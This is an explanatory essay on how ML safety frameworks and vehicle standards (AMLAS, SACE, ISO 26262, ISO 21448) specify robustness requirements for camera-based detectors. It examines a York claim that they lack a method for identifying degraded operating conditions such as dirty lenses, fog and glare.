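# How AI safety frameworks leave open the identification of degraded operating conditions for robustness requirements

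## Robustness requirements and the gap claimed in them

In safety engineering, a robustness requirement states the range of conditions over which a system must keep doing its task well enough. These requirements matter for systems that use machine learning (ML) because a learned model's accuracy can change sharply when its input changes. A detector that finds nearly every pedestrian in clear daylight may miss many of them in fog, or when dirt covers part of the camera lens. Under published guidance on ML safety, developers must set robustness requirements. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper from the University of York and two partner universities, argues that this guidance lacks a method for finding all the conditions that belong in the range.

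An ML component is the part of a system whose behaviour developers obtained by training on data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines the component to include both the trained model and the computing platform that runs it. The component is part of a larger system, such as a car or a hospital's screening service, and whoever approves that system may want a safety case. AMLAS adopts a definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that the system is safe for a given use in a given operating environment. Safety cases now have regulatory weight for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for such vehicles and built them around a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules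 allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

The closing words of the definition limit a safety argument to the environment it describes, so a developer who tested a detector only in clear weather has no argument that it is safe in fog.

### From a hazard to a requirement on a model

Safety engineers start with the whole system and work down to its components. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) does this for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, an example that later York papers reuse. The hazard is that the car fails to stop for someone on the crossing, so the vehicle is required to stop if a pedestrian is crossing. This requirement would apply to any car, with or without ML. The engineers then divide the job among the car's components. The object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the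 crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away.

Gauerhof and colleagues base the 50 metres on braking distance. They assume a car at 60 km/h that slows by about 20 km/h each second on a damp road, and they put the comfortable stopping distance at around 50 metres. Steady braking at that rate would stop the car in three seconds and roughly 25 metres, so their figure is about double the distance needed, whether or not they intended a margin. The detector may also miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five, which is tolerable because the camera delivers 30 images a second and the next component ignores single-frame changes. It must also place each person within 50 centimetres of the true position.

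Because the requirements so far don't refer to machine learning, they need one more translation before a developer can check them on a model. In Hawkins and colleagues' version, the rectangle that the detector draws around a pedestrian may be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest rectangle that would hold the whole person.

Aviation engineers can also derive a numerical limit for a component from a system-level limit. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Loss of the warning counts as a minor failure, for which civil aviation guidance allows a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to limit the probability of missed signs to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai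 assumes there are two signs in an average flight and so halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the learned component. Pai then uses that limit to calculate how many of 12 successive images must contain a detection before the system confirms a sign, and how often the model may miss a sign in a single image.

Pai assumes a normally working camera, with correct calibration and a stable mounting, to keep the illustration simple. The numbers do not follow without this assumption.

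### Performance and robustness

Pai's targets are performance requirements, as are the 50-metre rule and the limit of one missed frame in five. They state how well the component must do its task but don't specify the weather or the state of the lens. A robustness requirement also specifies the conditions under which the component must still perform that well.

Suppose the pedestrian detector meets all its targets on a clear morning with a clean lens. A week later, road dirt covers part of the lens. Only the image has changed, so the car must still detect pedestrians from the same distance to stop in time. If the detector now misses people, whether it has breached a requirement depends on whether somebody included dirty lenses in the specified conditions. Benchmarks cited in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) show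 that the performance of modern detectors can drop severely when their images differ from those used in training.

The industry's standard way to describe conditions outside the car is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The usual definition, from the engineering body SAE, covers the environment, geography, time of day, and features of the traffic and the road. In the crossing example, the ODD is UK roads in daylight, in variable weather. A developer who excludes night from the ODD need not show that the detector works at night, provided that something stops the car from driving itself then. But the boundary of an ODD can be vague. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a literature survey, reports that automotive engineers have yet to settle how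 much detail an ODD needs or how to represent it in a standard form.

Gauerhof and colleagues wrote two robustness requirements for their detector. The detector must perform as required in all situations that the car may encounter within the ODD, and it must do so in the face of defined component failures. Fog falls under the first requirement, while a scratched lens, which is their example, falls under the second, as would a dirty one.

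They then tried to check a trained detector against these requirements using JAAD, a public set of driving videos. Averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, the detector missed 29% of pedestrians taller than 50 pixels in the image, and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels, who are generally further away. Robustness was harder to assess than performance. The videos showed snow on the ground but no falling snow or fog, although the ODD included fog. On the snowy clips the detector did somewhat better with small, unobscured pedestrians, missing 39% of them, which probably reflects the choice of clips more than any effect of snow. The team could not assess robustness to lens wear because they had neither a set of images from worn cameras nor a validated way to simulate wear on clean images.

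*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, also relies on conditions defined elsewhere. Its recognition component must identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" once the radar indicates that a collision is less than four seconds away. The four-second threshold was checked by calculating braking distances at different speeds. The range of conditions depends on what counts as "valid", just as the meaning of "defined component failures" depends on someone defining those failures.

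An open US investigation illustrates the risk of leaving degraded operating conditions unclear. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

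In July 2026 NHTSA followed up with a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking which reduced-visibility conditions the system can and cannot recognise, and how its detection distance in fog, smoke and glare compares with that in clear, well-lit conditions. The defect was still only alleged. A developer with written robustness requirements, and test results for each, would already have many of the answers on file.

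### The claim and its support

Near the end of their introduction, Shahbeigi and colleagues write that existing frameworks accept that robustness matters but give developers no systematic and manageable method for finding "the full range of degraded conditions". They cite three sources: AMLAS, York's own guidance for building the safety case of an ML component; ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of a road vehicle's intended functions; and a 2017 conference paper by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann on the safety case for machine learning in highly automated driving.

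The claimed gap concerns how a developer is to identify degraded operating conditions. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, describes ISO 21448 as emphasising unknown hazardous scenarios and the need to identify them, but a standard can emphasise that need without explaining how to meet it.

Shahbeigi and colleagues do not examine the three sources at length. Their paper is short, and the sentence introduces their own proposal, a grid of combinations of camera defects. The university's record places the paper at a workshop on trustworthy AI, part of a requirements-engineering conference in September 2025. Citing the sentence as the result of a review would be a mistake, because it is there to motivate new work.

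"Full range" also needs a careful reading. The same paper's abstract warns that writing requirements for every possible sensor degradation leads to unmanageable complexity and inevitable gaps. The paper therefore seems to call for a finite list of conditions, short enough to work through, with some reason to think that it represents the rest, and it can hardly fault the frameworks for failing to cover every physical state of a lens. Such a list is hard to produce. A developer can shorten it by merging light dirt with heavy dirt, but this assumes that the difference does not affect the detector, and only tests can show whether it does.

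In their survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that AMLAS and SACE, its companion guidance for whole autonomous systems, are valuable but give no detailed method for structuring ML safety requirements, judging whether the requirements are sufficient, or tracing them back to the system's hazards. They also found no agreed definition of robustness. Researchers often define it narrowly, as tolerance of image noise or of adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool the model), and leave out the wider operating context.

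York's publications define robustness differently. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues define it relative to the training data: a robust model performs well on inputs that are different from its training examples but similar to them. They add that this covers sensor failure and environmental uncertainty such as flooded roads. Shahbeigi and colleagues (2025) define it relative to operating conditions. If a developer adds thousands of dirty-lens images to the training set, a dirty lens arguably stops being a robustness matter under the AMLAS definition but remains one under the 2025 definition. The 2025 definition suits a safety case better because a safety case has to address conditions on the road.

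Shahbeigi and Hawkins also note that "pedestrian" has no full specification, so a model learns what the word means from examples labelled by people, who are inconsistent. A list of weather conditions would not remove this difficulty. In an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues that the survey cites, participants labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and matched their earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Labelling is unlikely to be easier when the images come from a dirty camera.

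The survey only partly supports the gap claim. It does not single out the identification of degraded conditions, and its criticism about missing methods covers AMLAS and SACE but not ISO 21448 or the 2017 paper. The two York papers are also not independent of each other, since Shahbeigi is the first author of both and Hawkins is a co-author of both. The criticism of AMLAS is more credible because Hawkins, who is also the first author of AMLAS, accepts it, but it is still the view of one group.

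In a study from outside York, *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 experts on automotive perception and found a slightly different problem, which is that written requirements fall behind as teams retrain models and upgrade sensors. When a new camera changes the resolution or the field of view, teams do not always update the figures in design and test documents. A list of degraded conditions that was adequate for the old camera could go out of date in the same way.

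### The questions inside the claim

The sentence from York combines several questions that may have different answers. The first is what counts as degraded. Dirt on a lens plainly does. Rain is less clear, because the regulator's letter to Tesla treats general rain and darkness as conditions that a car may be able to overcome with wipers and headlights. A detector may also fail on a pedestrian in an odd costume even though nothing is wrong with the image.

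Checking the claim means reading the three frameworks, other standards and the law. If any of them contains a workable method for identifying degraded operating conditions, the claim is too strong. If none does, developers may still find methods for listing them elsewhere in engineering. The problem would then be more that the texts don't refer to these methods than that the methods are unknown.

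Conditions also combine, so a detector that copes with a dirty lens or low sun alone may fail when low sun shines on a dirty lens. Ten factors with three states each give 59,049 combinations, too many to write a requirement for each by hand, so a developer needs a reason to leave most of them out.

A requirement also needs to limit how much degradation it covers, because "dirty lens" can mean anything from a few specks to a coat of mud. The car needs a safe response when conditions exceed that limit. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe a proposal from Hu and colleagues that bases the limit on human ability. If a human driver can still detect the object in an altered image, the detector should too.

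The hardest question is whether anyone can show that a list of degraded conditions is complete. Gauerhof and colleagues could see that their ODD included fog and their videos did not, but they could not make that comparison for a condition nobody wrote down. They leave unanticipated failures to the safety case for the whole vehicle, so another team of engineers has to foresee them.

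## What counts as a degraded operating condition

A degraded operating condition is a state of the environment, the sensor or the surrounding system that worsens an ML component's input. The obvious baseline is the image that a fully working camera would take of the same scene in clear daylight. Compared with that image, fog and a cracked lens degrade the input, but a pedestrian's odd costume does not, because the camera still records it clearly.

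Shahbeigi and colleagues claim that the frameworks give no method for finding degraded operating conditions, without defining the term. Other authors and standards use different criteria for what counts as degraded: what is broken, what the developer specified, who caused the problem, or what happened to the image.

### Four distinctions

ISO 26262, the international standard on the functional safety of vehicle electronics, deals with broken equipment. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sets out its terms. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, such as a dead pixel in a camera. An error is a difference between a measured value and the correct one, such as the black dot that the pixel leaves in each picture. A failure occurs when a fault ends an intended behaviour, for example when the dead pixel leaves the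 camera unable to do its job. A camera in fog has no fault, because it records the fog accurately and no repair will improve the picture.

Possenti and colleagues nevertheless call both kinds of problem faults, since both corrupt the perception software's input, and sort them by root cause. This sorting is partly a matter of judgement, as they class contamination as environmental, while Shahbeigi and colleagues put contaminants under usage, together with scratches. Shahbeigi and colleagues focus on the camera, and their table of 22 factors includes low light and extreme temperature but not fog or rain.

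A condition can also degrade the input and lie outside the operational design domain (ODD), as fog does if the developer excludes it. The ODD in ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the state of the driving system, including its sensing capability, so a developer could write a limit on lens wear into it. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the ODD of a lane-centring system through environmental attributes such as scenery and weather, which leaves no obvious place for the state of a lens.

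Under ISO 21448, engineers must still consider fog even if they exclude it from the ODD. The standard treats a driver who switches the system on outside its ODD as misusing it, and engineers must consider misuse that they can reasonably foresee.

Mud and spray paint can hide the same part of a lens, but only the paint is likely to have been put there maliciously. Shahbeigi and colleagues include malicious attacks among their camera factors. Hawkins and colleagues count a security requirement as an ML safety requirement only if it affects how safety-critical the model's output is. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, but it includes accidents by users. The 2021 draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, gives the example of someone who opens a door and unintentionally blocks a sensor's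 view.

The last distinction is between a cause and its effect on the data. A scratch is a cause, and the changed image that reaches the model is its effect. Shahbeigi and colleagues record whether each factor changes pixel intensity (the brightness and colour of a point in the image), pixel position (where the point appears), or both. Several causes can have the same effect. For example, a knock to the car, a badly fitted camera and a loose mounting can all shift the picture. A list of effects may therefore be shorter than a list of causes, and it is closer to what the model has to handle. But it doesn't show how often a condition will occur or whether a mechanic can fix it.

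A degradation's effect on the image is also different from its effect on the detector, but Shahbeigi and colleagues conflate the two. In their example, a scratch on the lens is "low" if the AI can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs object detection. A requirement to detect pedestrians reliably through a "high" scratch would then contradict itself, and testers could not grade a lens without first running the model. Grading by the size of the scratch or the loss of contrast would avoid both problems.

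### How three standards divide the causes

ISO 26262 assumes that a vehicle's intended functions are safe and covers electrical and electronic faults that make the vehicle deviate from them. That assumption is doubtful for a camera that has no fault but cannot see through fog. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such faults. One cause ISO lists is a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input or to diverse environmental conditions, and it notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

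The standard explains these hazards with two terms. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in the specification, or a limit on what the technology can do, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions. ISO's example of a poor specification is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody specified that sign. Its examples of technical limits include a sensor's limited range. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that activates the insufficiency and so sets off a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. (Both definitions also cover a system's inability to prevent or handle certain kinds of misuse.)

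In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the insufficiency may be the system's low perception accuracy.

ISO thus defines a triggering condition by its consequences, whereas whether a condition is degraded depends only on the input. Light fog that the detector can handle is a degraded condition but not a triggering one. The road sign is a triggering condition because it causes dangerous braking, even if the camera shows it clearly. Until engineers establish that a condition can cause such a reaction, ISO calls it a potential triggering condition. A list of confirmed triggering conditions would therefore be a poor substitute for a robustness requirement, which has to state the conditions in which the detector must work rather than those in which the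 system goes wrong.

A third standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks. It sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electronic systems, including their components and interfaces (ISO/SAE, 2021). An overview table in ISO 21448 lists it as the only standard for attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. The table lists ISO 26262 for electronic faults and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. For the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including weather and electromagnetic interference, it lists ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and several other standards.

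ISO accepts that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because they need different countermeasures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this separation because engineers have to keep the activities and documents of two frameworks consistent. The paper also found no way to validate an ISO 26262 safety concept in the presence of sensor noise using the measures in that standard.

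A camera lens that loses a little clarity each year can fall between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Under ISO 26262, the lens has a fault once its condition is abnormal, but someone has to decide how much haze is abnormal. Haze below that threshold limits the camera's capability, which belongs under ISO 21448, and low sun might be enough to trigger a missed detection. If nobody sets the threshold, the team responsible for faults can treat the lens as normal while the team responsible for insufficiencies assumes that it is new. Possenti and colleagues describe a similar danger with calibration, where they call gradual drift "particularly insidious" because the system keeps operating while its sensors agree less and less.

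Conditions with combined causes are also hard to classify. Possenti and colleagues describe a small crack that lets moisture into a lens, where the crack and the condensation together scatter the light. The crack is a hardware fault and the condensation is environmental. Engineers could analyse the combination under ISO 21448, which allows a scene description to include failed vehicle parts, but that standard does not apply to faults that ISO 26262 covers.

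Possenti and colleagues built software that simulates sensor problems, and it gives a rough idea of how much a team would miss by using only one standard. Of its 41 camera routines, 25 simulate hardware, calibration or software faults, which they match to ISO 26262. Another 13 simulate environmental problems and fit ISO 21448, and three combine causes. A team that took its conditions only from ISO 21448 could therefore overlook more than half of these problems, although the count does not measure how often each one occurs on the road.

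### Different meanings of robustness

The AMLAS definition of robustness compares inputs with the training data and covers both sides of this division, flooded roads as well as sensor failure. Hawkins and colleagues also go beyond degraded conditions in one example robustness requirement, which says that the component must identify a person whatever the person's pose relative to the camera. An unusual pose makes detection harder without degrading the image.

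In the lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues define robustness as safe behaviour when the attributes of the ODD vary. They divide the ODD into partial operational domains (PODs), such as highway driving in sun and highway driving in rain, and attach performance requirements to them. They add PODs until they cover everything in the ODD relevant to the model. They say this departs from AMLAS, which suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately. This approach also makes robustness depend on how the developer writes the ODD, so a failed sensor counts as a degraded condition only if the ODD has an attribute for it.

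Someone must also decide which attributes matter. The lane-centring study suggests including road surface quality but says ambient temperature may not be relevant. The July 2025 position paper, with the same first author, lists extreme temperature as a camera noise factor. Both can be right, since heat may affect a camera without changing the lane markings, but an engineer who thinks only about the road will leave temperature out.

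Pai uses "ODD" in yet another way, for a description of the inputs that a model may receive. In this view, a model that fails on abnormal inputs shows that its developers defined the ODD and the distribution of inputs inadequately. Aviation engineers already treat a lack of robustness in conventional software as a defect in the requirements. Pai therefore wants the ODD to include abnormal and limiting inputs as well as normal ones, and proposes dividing the model's error rate into two parts:

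total error = error from lack of robustness + error from inadequate generalisation

Here, generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs the model did not see in training. For the airport-sign detector, the total may be no more than about 0.124 per image. Pai leaves the question of how to express the robustness part to future work.

This approach stops developers from setting abnormal inputs aside as a separate problem, but rare conditions contribute little to the total error. Suppose that dirt affects 1% of the images and the model misses the sign in all of them. That adds only 0.01 to the error, so a model that fails whenever the lens is dirty could still meet the limit. The dirt would probably affect all 12 successive images that the system checks, so the pilot would get no warning. The lane-centring study's approach would expose this failure only if somebody had created a dirty-lens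 POD, because the performance requirement would then have to hold in that POD by itself.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the definitions to six conditions a car might encounter. The middle column gives the standard that would require engineers to list each condition, as far as the standards' scopes determine this.

| Condition | Vehicle standard | In the York table of camera factors? |
|---|---|---|
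| Low sun | ISO 21448 | Yes, in effect, as sensor saturation |
| Scratched lens | ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 | Yes |
| Curved windscreen | ISO 21448 | Yes |
| Dropped frames | ISO 26262 if a fault causes them, otherwise ISO 21448 | Not if lost frames are the only effect |
| Traffic lights dark after a power cut | ISO 21448 | No |
| Sticker on a road sign | ISO/SAE 21434 or ISO 21448 | Only as a malicious attack |

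Low sun causes the least disagreement. The camera works properly, the cause is natural, and glare changes the pixel intensity. Possenti and colleagues class low sun as environmental. Under ISO 21448 it is a potential triggering condition, and the related insufficiency is the limited range of brightness the camera can record. AMLAS would also cover it, since Hawkins and colleagues give a defined range of lighting conditions as an example of a robustness requirement.

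Whether a scratched lens counts as a degraded operating condition depends on how bad the scratch is and on whether glass counts as part of an electronic system. Possenti and colleagues class damaged lenses as hardware faults. ISO 21448 allows engineers to consider the limits of non-electronic parts where these matter, so a light scratch could fall under that standard. The choice of standard may affect what engineers test. ISO 26262 aims to avoid and control failures, and a team might meet it by identifying the damage and stopping the car, without running the detector on images taken through a scratched lens.

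A curved windscreen distorts every image a camera takes through it, even when nothing has broken or changed. ISO says the windscreen's optical properties can matter for a camera under ISO 21448. Under AMLAS, the distortion is arguably not a robustness matter if the developer collected the training images through the same type of windscreen. It could become one if a garage fits a replacement with a slightly different shape.

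Shahbeigi and colleagues exclude factors that only reduce the frame rate or drop frames, because these do not directly affect the visual content the AI processes. This is reasonable for a model that looks at one image at a time, but the rest of the car still needs images at a steady rate. In the lane-centring study, the software may fill gaps by extrapolating from earlier detections for at most 0.94 seconds, in which the car travels about 29 metres at the study's speed of 31 metres per second. Frames lost to a firmware error would fall under ISO 26262. If a processor is working properly but skips frames because it is overloaded, the cause is closer to the "limited calculation performance" that ISO gives as an example of an insufficiency.

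When a power cut turns off the traffic lights, the camera can still deliver a clear picture of the dark signal, so the input is not degraded. The car may still respond incorrectly. This case resembles ISO's example of an uncommon road sign. If nobody specified how the car should treat a dark signal, the specification is insufficient and the dark signal is the triggering condition. At night, the power cut also turns off the street lamps, which causes low light, a condition listed in the York table.

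The camera also faithfully records a sticker on a road sign. If a child put it there for fun, it is part of the vehicle's surroundings, and ISO 21448 applies. If somebody designed it to fool the detector, ISO 21448 probably excludes it as a cybersecurity threat. Whether ISO/SAE 21434 then covers it is debatable. That standard concerns the vehicle's electronics, and the attacker has touched only the sign, but one could argue that the camera is an interface and the model's weakness is a vulnerability. The two stickers may look identical, so the detector needs the same robustness to both. ISO 34502, which gives guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation for automated highway driving, also leaves out cybersecurity (ISO, 2022), so it gives a team that relies on it no reason to test a sticker designed to fool the detector.

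### Lists without a shared boundary

A list of degraded conditions can be complete only relative to a definition. The York table could include every factor that alters an image and still omit lost frames. Low sun, glare, a saturated sensor and changed pixel intensity may also count as one entry or four, depending on the team, so a claim to have covered 90% of conditions means little without the definition. ISO 34501, a vocabulary for test scenarios, warns that some of its terms might not be identical to those in related documents, and lists ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 among the standards it overlaps with (ISO, 2022).

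The York claim about "the full range of degraded conditions" has the same difficulty. If the range covers only conditions that worsen the camera's image, engineers can at least go through the camera part by part, then consider what lies between it and the scene. If it covers everything that might make a detector fail, it includes costumes and stickers, and engineers have no obvious place to stop looking.

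A more practical risk is that nobody takes responsibility for a condition. Two teams can each finish a list in good faith and both leave out the ageing lens. The lane-centring study asks engineers to document any ODD attributes they leave out as irrelevant to the model. If they also recorded the faults and attacks they left out, and the team responsible for each, they would be more likely to notice that no team was responsible for the lens.

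## What the three criticised frameworks ask for

The three sources that the York position paper criticises (AMLAS, ISO 21448 and the 2017 conference paper) require some things of developers and only suggest others. Most of their guidance on finding degraded operating conditions is suggestion.

### Robustness requirements in AMLAS

In Stage 2 of AMLAS's six stages, developers translate the safety requirements for a component into requirements for the model inside it. Hawkins and colleagues use "shall" only for required steps, and use notes and examples only for clarification. Robustness is compulsory, because the ML safety requirements "shall always include requirements for performance and robustness". Developers must also write down their assumptions about the operating environment, analyse the safety of the model's outputs in detail, and pass the results to the engineers who assess the whole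 system.

The advice on which conditions to cover comes in a note, so developers may ignore it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest thinking about the dimensions along which the model's input can vary. Inputs can vary within the domain itself, for example between patients of different ethnicity, or because of external factors, including environmental effects and sensor limits. Engineers can also start from their knowledge of how a technology tends to fail. For a camera, that might lead them to consider haze and dead pixels. The note gives no method for working through a dimension or deciding when to stop looking.

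An omission in Stage 2 can carry over into later stages. In Stage 3, developers specify the data for training and testing, and Hawkins and colleagues advise them to relate it to the dimensions of variation listed in the safety requirements. If the requirements don't mention a dirty lens, developers have no reason to collect images taken through one. The test set will probably lack such images too, so the detector can pass every test despite the omission.

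Developers must validate the requirements before they move on, and AMLAS describes the two most common ways to do this. In a review, domain experts read the documents and judge whether the requirements will make the system safe. In a simulation, engineers build a system that obeys the requirements and watch how it behaves in a set of scenarios. Neither method is well suited to finding a condition missing from the list, because the reviewers may have the same background as the people who wrote it, and a simulation includes lens dirt only if somebody has programmed it in.

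Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that in an open environment it is very hard to formalise a credible, "let alone complete", set of concrete safety requirements. They also warn readers not to use AMLAS in isolation, and name the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448 among the documents that should accompany it. A carmaker could therefore argue that AMLAS was never meant to supply the search method, which should come from the automotive standard.

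The York group had noticed a similar gap before AMLAS appeared. In 2020, Gauerhof and colleagues wrote that an earlier process for building such safety arguments came with simple examples but no details of how to carry out its activities. They tried to supply those details in their pedestrian-crossing study.

### Six features for a stop-sign detector

A fuller worked example appeared five years later. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply AMLAS to a detector of stop signs. They begin with three requirements on the component:

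- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

For the model, they combine these into one measure, mean average precision. This is a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. Their performance requirement, MLR1, is a score of at least 0.90. Developers still have to show that a model with this score meets all three component requirements.

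The robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the detector must satisfy MLR1 over the features and ranges in the following table.

| Feature | States |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | none, minor, severe |

MLR2 is much more specific than the example in the 2021 guidance, which refers only to a "defined range of lighting conditions". A tester could start from this table after deciding how much rain counts as "high".

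Paterson and colleagues say that developers identify the features by analysing the operating domain and considering conditions they know or expect to affect the detector. For the stop-sign example, they choose weather, lighting and environment as categories, pick features within each, and set the limits in discussions with domain experts. They don't describe the analysis or any features they rejected. They present the table as a set of potential features and add that the safety argument will need to justify that the set is sufficient for the expected environment, but they don't give that justification for their example.

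It would be difficult to write. The table omits snow, although the car is meant for UK roads, and seems to contain nothing about the camera. It lists obscuration and damage under "environment", and one of the data requirements deals with partly hidden signs, so both features probably describe the sign rather than the camera. A scratched lens or a misaligned sensor would then be missing, even though Paterson and colleagues say elsewhere that robustness requirements should cover sensor noise.

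The table of camera factors by Shahbeigi and colleagues includes scratches and misalignment but not rain or fog, and it overlaps with the previous list mainly on light. Both lists are only illustrations, but the two teams worked on road-vehicle cameras at the same university, and Hawkins was a member of both. An assessor who received only one list would need some outside reason to ask for the factors in the other.

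Once a feature is on the list, AMLAS sets developers several tasks involving it. In the example, they must collect data for each viable combination of features, out of the 1,728 combinations the table allows. They check the data and find too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. For verification, they add images at the extremes of each range. They also ask experts which combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light, have caused problems for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems.

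Paterson and colleagues treat fog in the most detail. The aim is a detector that is no worse at spotting stop signs in fog than a highly competent human driver. They propose to test this with DeepCert, a tool for checking a model against increasing amounts of simulated fog. In an illustrative graph, the score falls below 0.90 once the fog level exceeds 0.5 on the tool's scale. If fog never gets that thick in normal operation, the developer can argue that the robustness requirement is met. This procedure measures how much fog the detector can tolerate, but it cannot identify other conditions the developer should have listed, such as snow.

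AMLAS includes a feedback loop that lets developers change the robustness requirements if they find during verification that the model breaks its requirements in some conditions. They can add a new condition to the list this way, but only if it happens to be present in the test data. Paterson and colleagues accept that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems and describe the completeness of an ODD as a subject of ongoing research.

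### Describing the operating context

AMLAS treats the description of the operating environment as an input that the system's safety engineers supply. York has separate guidance for those engineers, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, the current version of which is by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026). Shahbeigi and colleagues do not cite SACE in their sentence about the gap, but a defender of AMLAS could reasonably point to it.

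Under SACE, engineers must define an operational domain model, which is similar to an ODD but applies to any autonomous system. They must then check that its scope and level of detail are appropriate and document the result. Choosing the level of detail is a major difficulty, because a model that is too coarse misses differences that affect safety, while one that is too fine has too many combinations to analyse.

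SACE illustrates this with a delivery robot in an office. The model should include the material of the walls, not just "walls" and "doors", because lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent wall. The example is persuasive, but the engineer has to know this weakness of lidar and think of glass. SACE gives no procedure that would lead a less experienced engineer to include wall material.

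The safety case must then support the strong claim that the model includes information on all the elements that may affect safe operation. Elsewhere in SACE, Hawkins and colleagues say that an open environment such as an urban street has too many operating scenarios for anyone to specify exhaustively. The two positions are compatible, since a short list of elements can produce a huge number of scenarios. But the claim still requires the list of elements to be complete, and the evidence for it is a report on a validation that the developer designs.

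The guidance is more specific about how to validate operating scenarios. It recommends having a range of experienced stakeholders review the scenarios, using simulations to understand them, and comparing the scenarios with data from systems already in use. Field data has an advantage over review and simulation because it can include situations that no participant imagined, but a developer with a new kind of vehicle will have little of it.

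SACE first appeared in July 2022. Its July 2026 revision, published a year after the York position paper, mainly changed the verification stage. The revision history lists only a few minor changes elsewhere, so the revision was evidently not an attempt to close the gap.

In a related York paper, *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins do offer a procedure for building the model. They prefer to start with a rough description of the environment and add detail only when safety analysis shows a need for it. The team repeats the analysis after each design decision. They reject the alternative of trying to classify every conceivable object by size, colour, texture and so on, because it would produce a huge amount of detail, much of it irrelevant to safety, and could lead the team to build capabilities that the system doesn't need.

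In their example, moisture might make the floor slippery or obscure a lens, but the engineer cannot know which effect matters until the team has chosen the tyres and the camera. The first version of the model therefore contains only "moisture", and the team adds rainfall or lens obscuration later if the analysis shows it is needed.

This is closer to a method than anything in AMLAS, because it gives engineers an order of work and a reason to leave things out. It is also somewhat circular, since the safety analysis determines what detail the model needs, but the analysts work from the model. Lens obscuration comes up in the example because the rough description already included moisture. A cause outside that description, such as a manufacturing defect in the lens, would have to be identified some other way. Osborne and Hawkins proposed their approach for review and were still developing the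 robot they planned to use to refine it.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 starts from the assumption that engineers will not know every dangerous scenario in advance. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, set out the four areas into which the standard divides the scenarios in an ODD:

- **Area 1:** known scenarios that are not hazardous, such as light rain in which the team has shown that the detector works.
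- **Area 2:** known hazardous scenarios, such as thick fog in which the team knows that the detector misses pedestrians.
- **Area 3:** unknown hazardous scenarios, which might include a film of road salt on the lens in low sun if nobody has thought of it.
- **Area 4:** unknown scenarios that are not hazardous, such as an unlisted pattern of dirt that the detector can handle.

(The examples do not come from the standard.) The goal is to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3. When engineers discover the salt film, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. They can then modify the system or restrict its use until the scenario is no longer hazardous.

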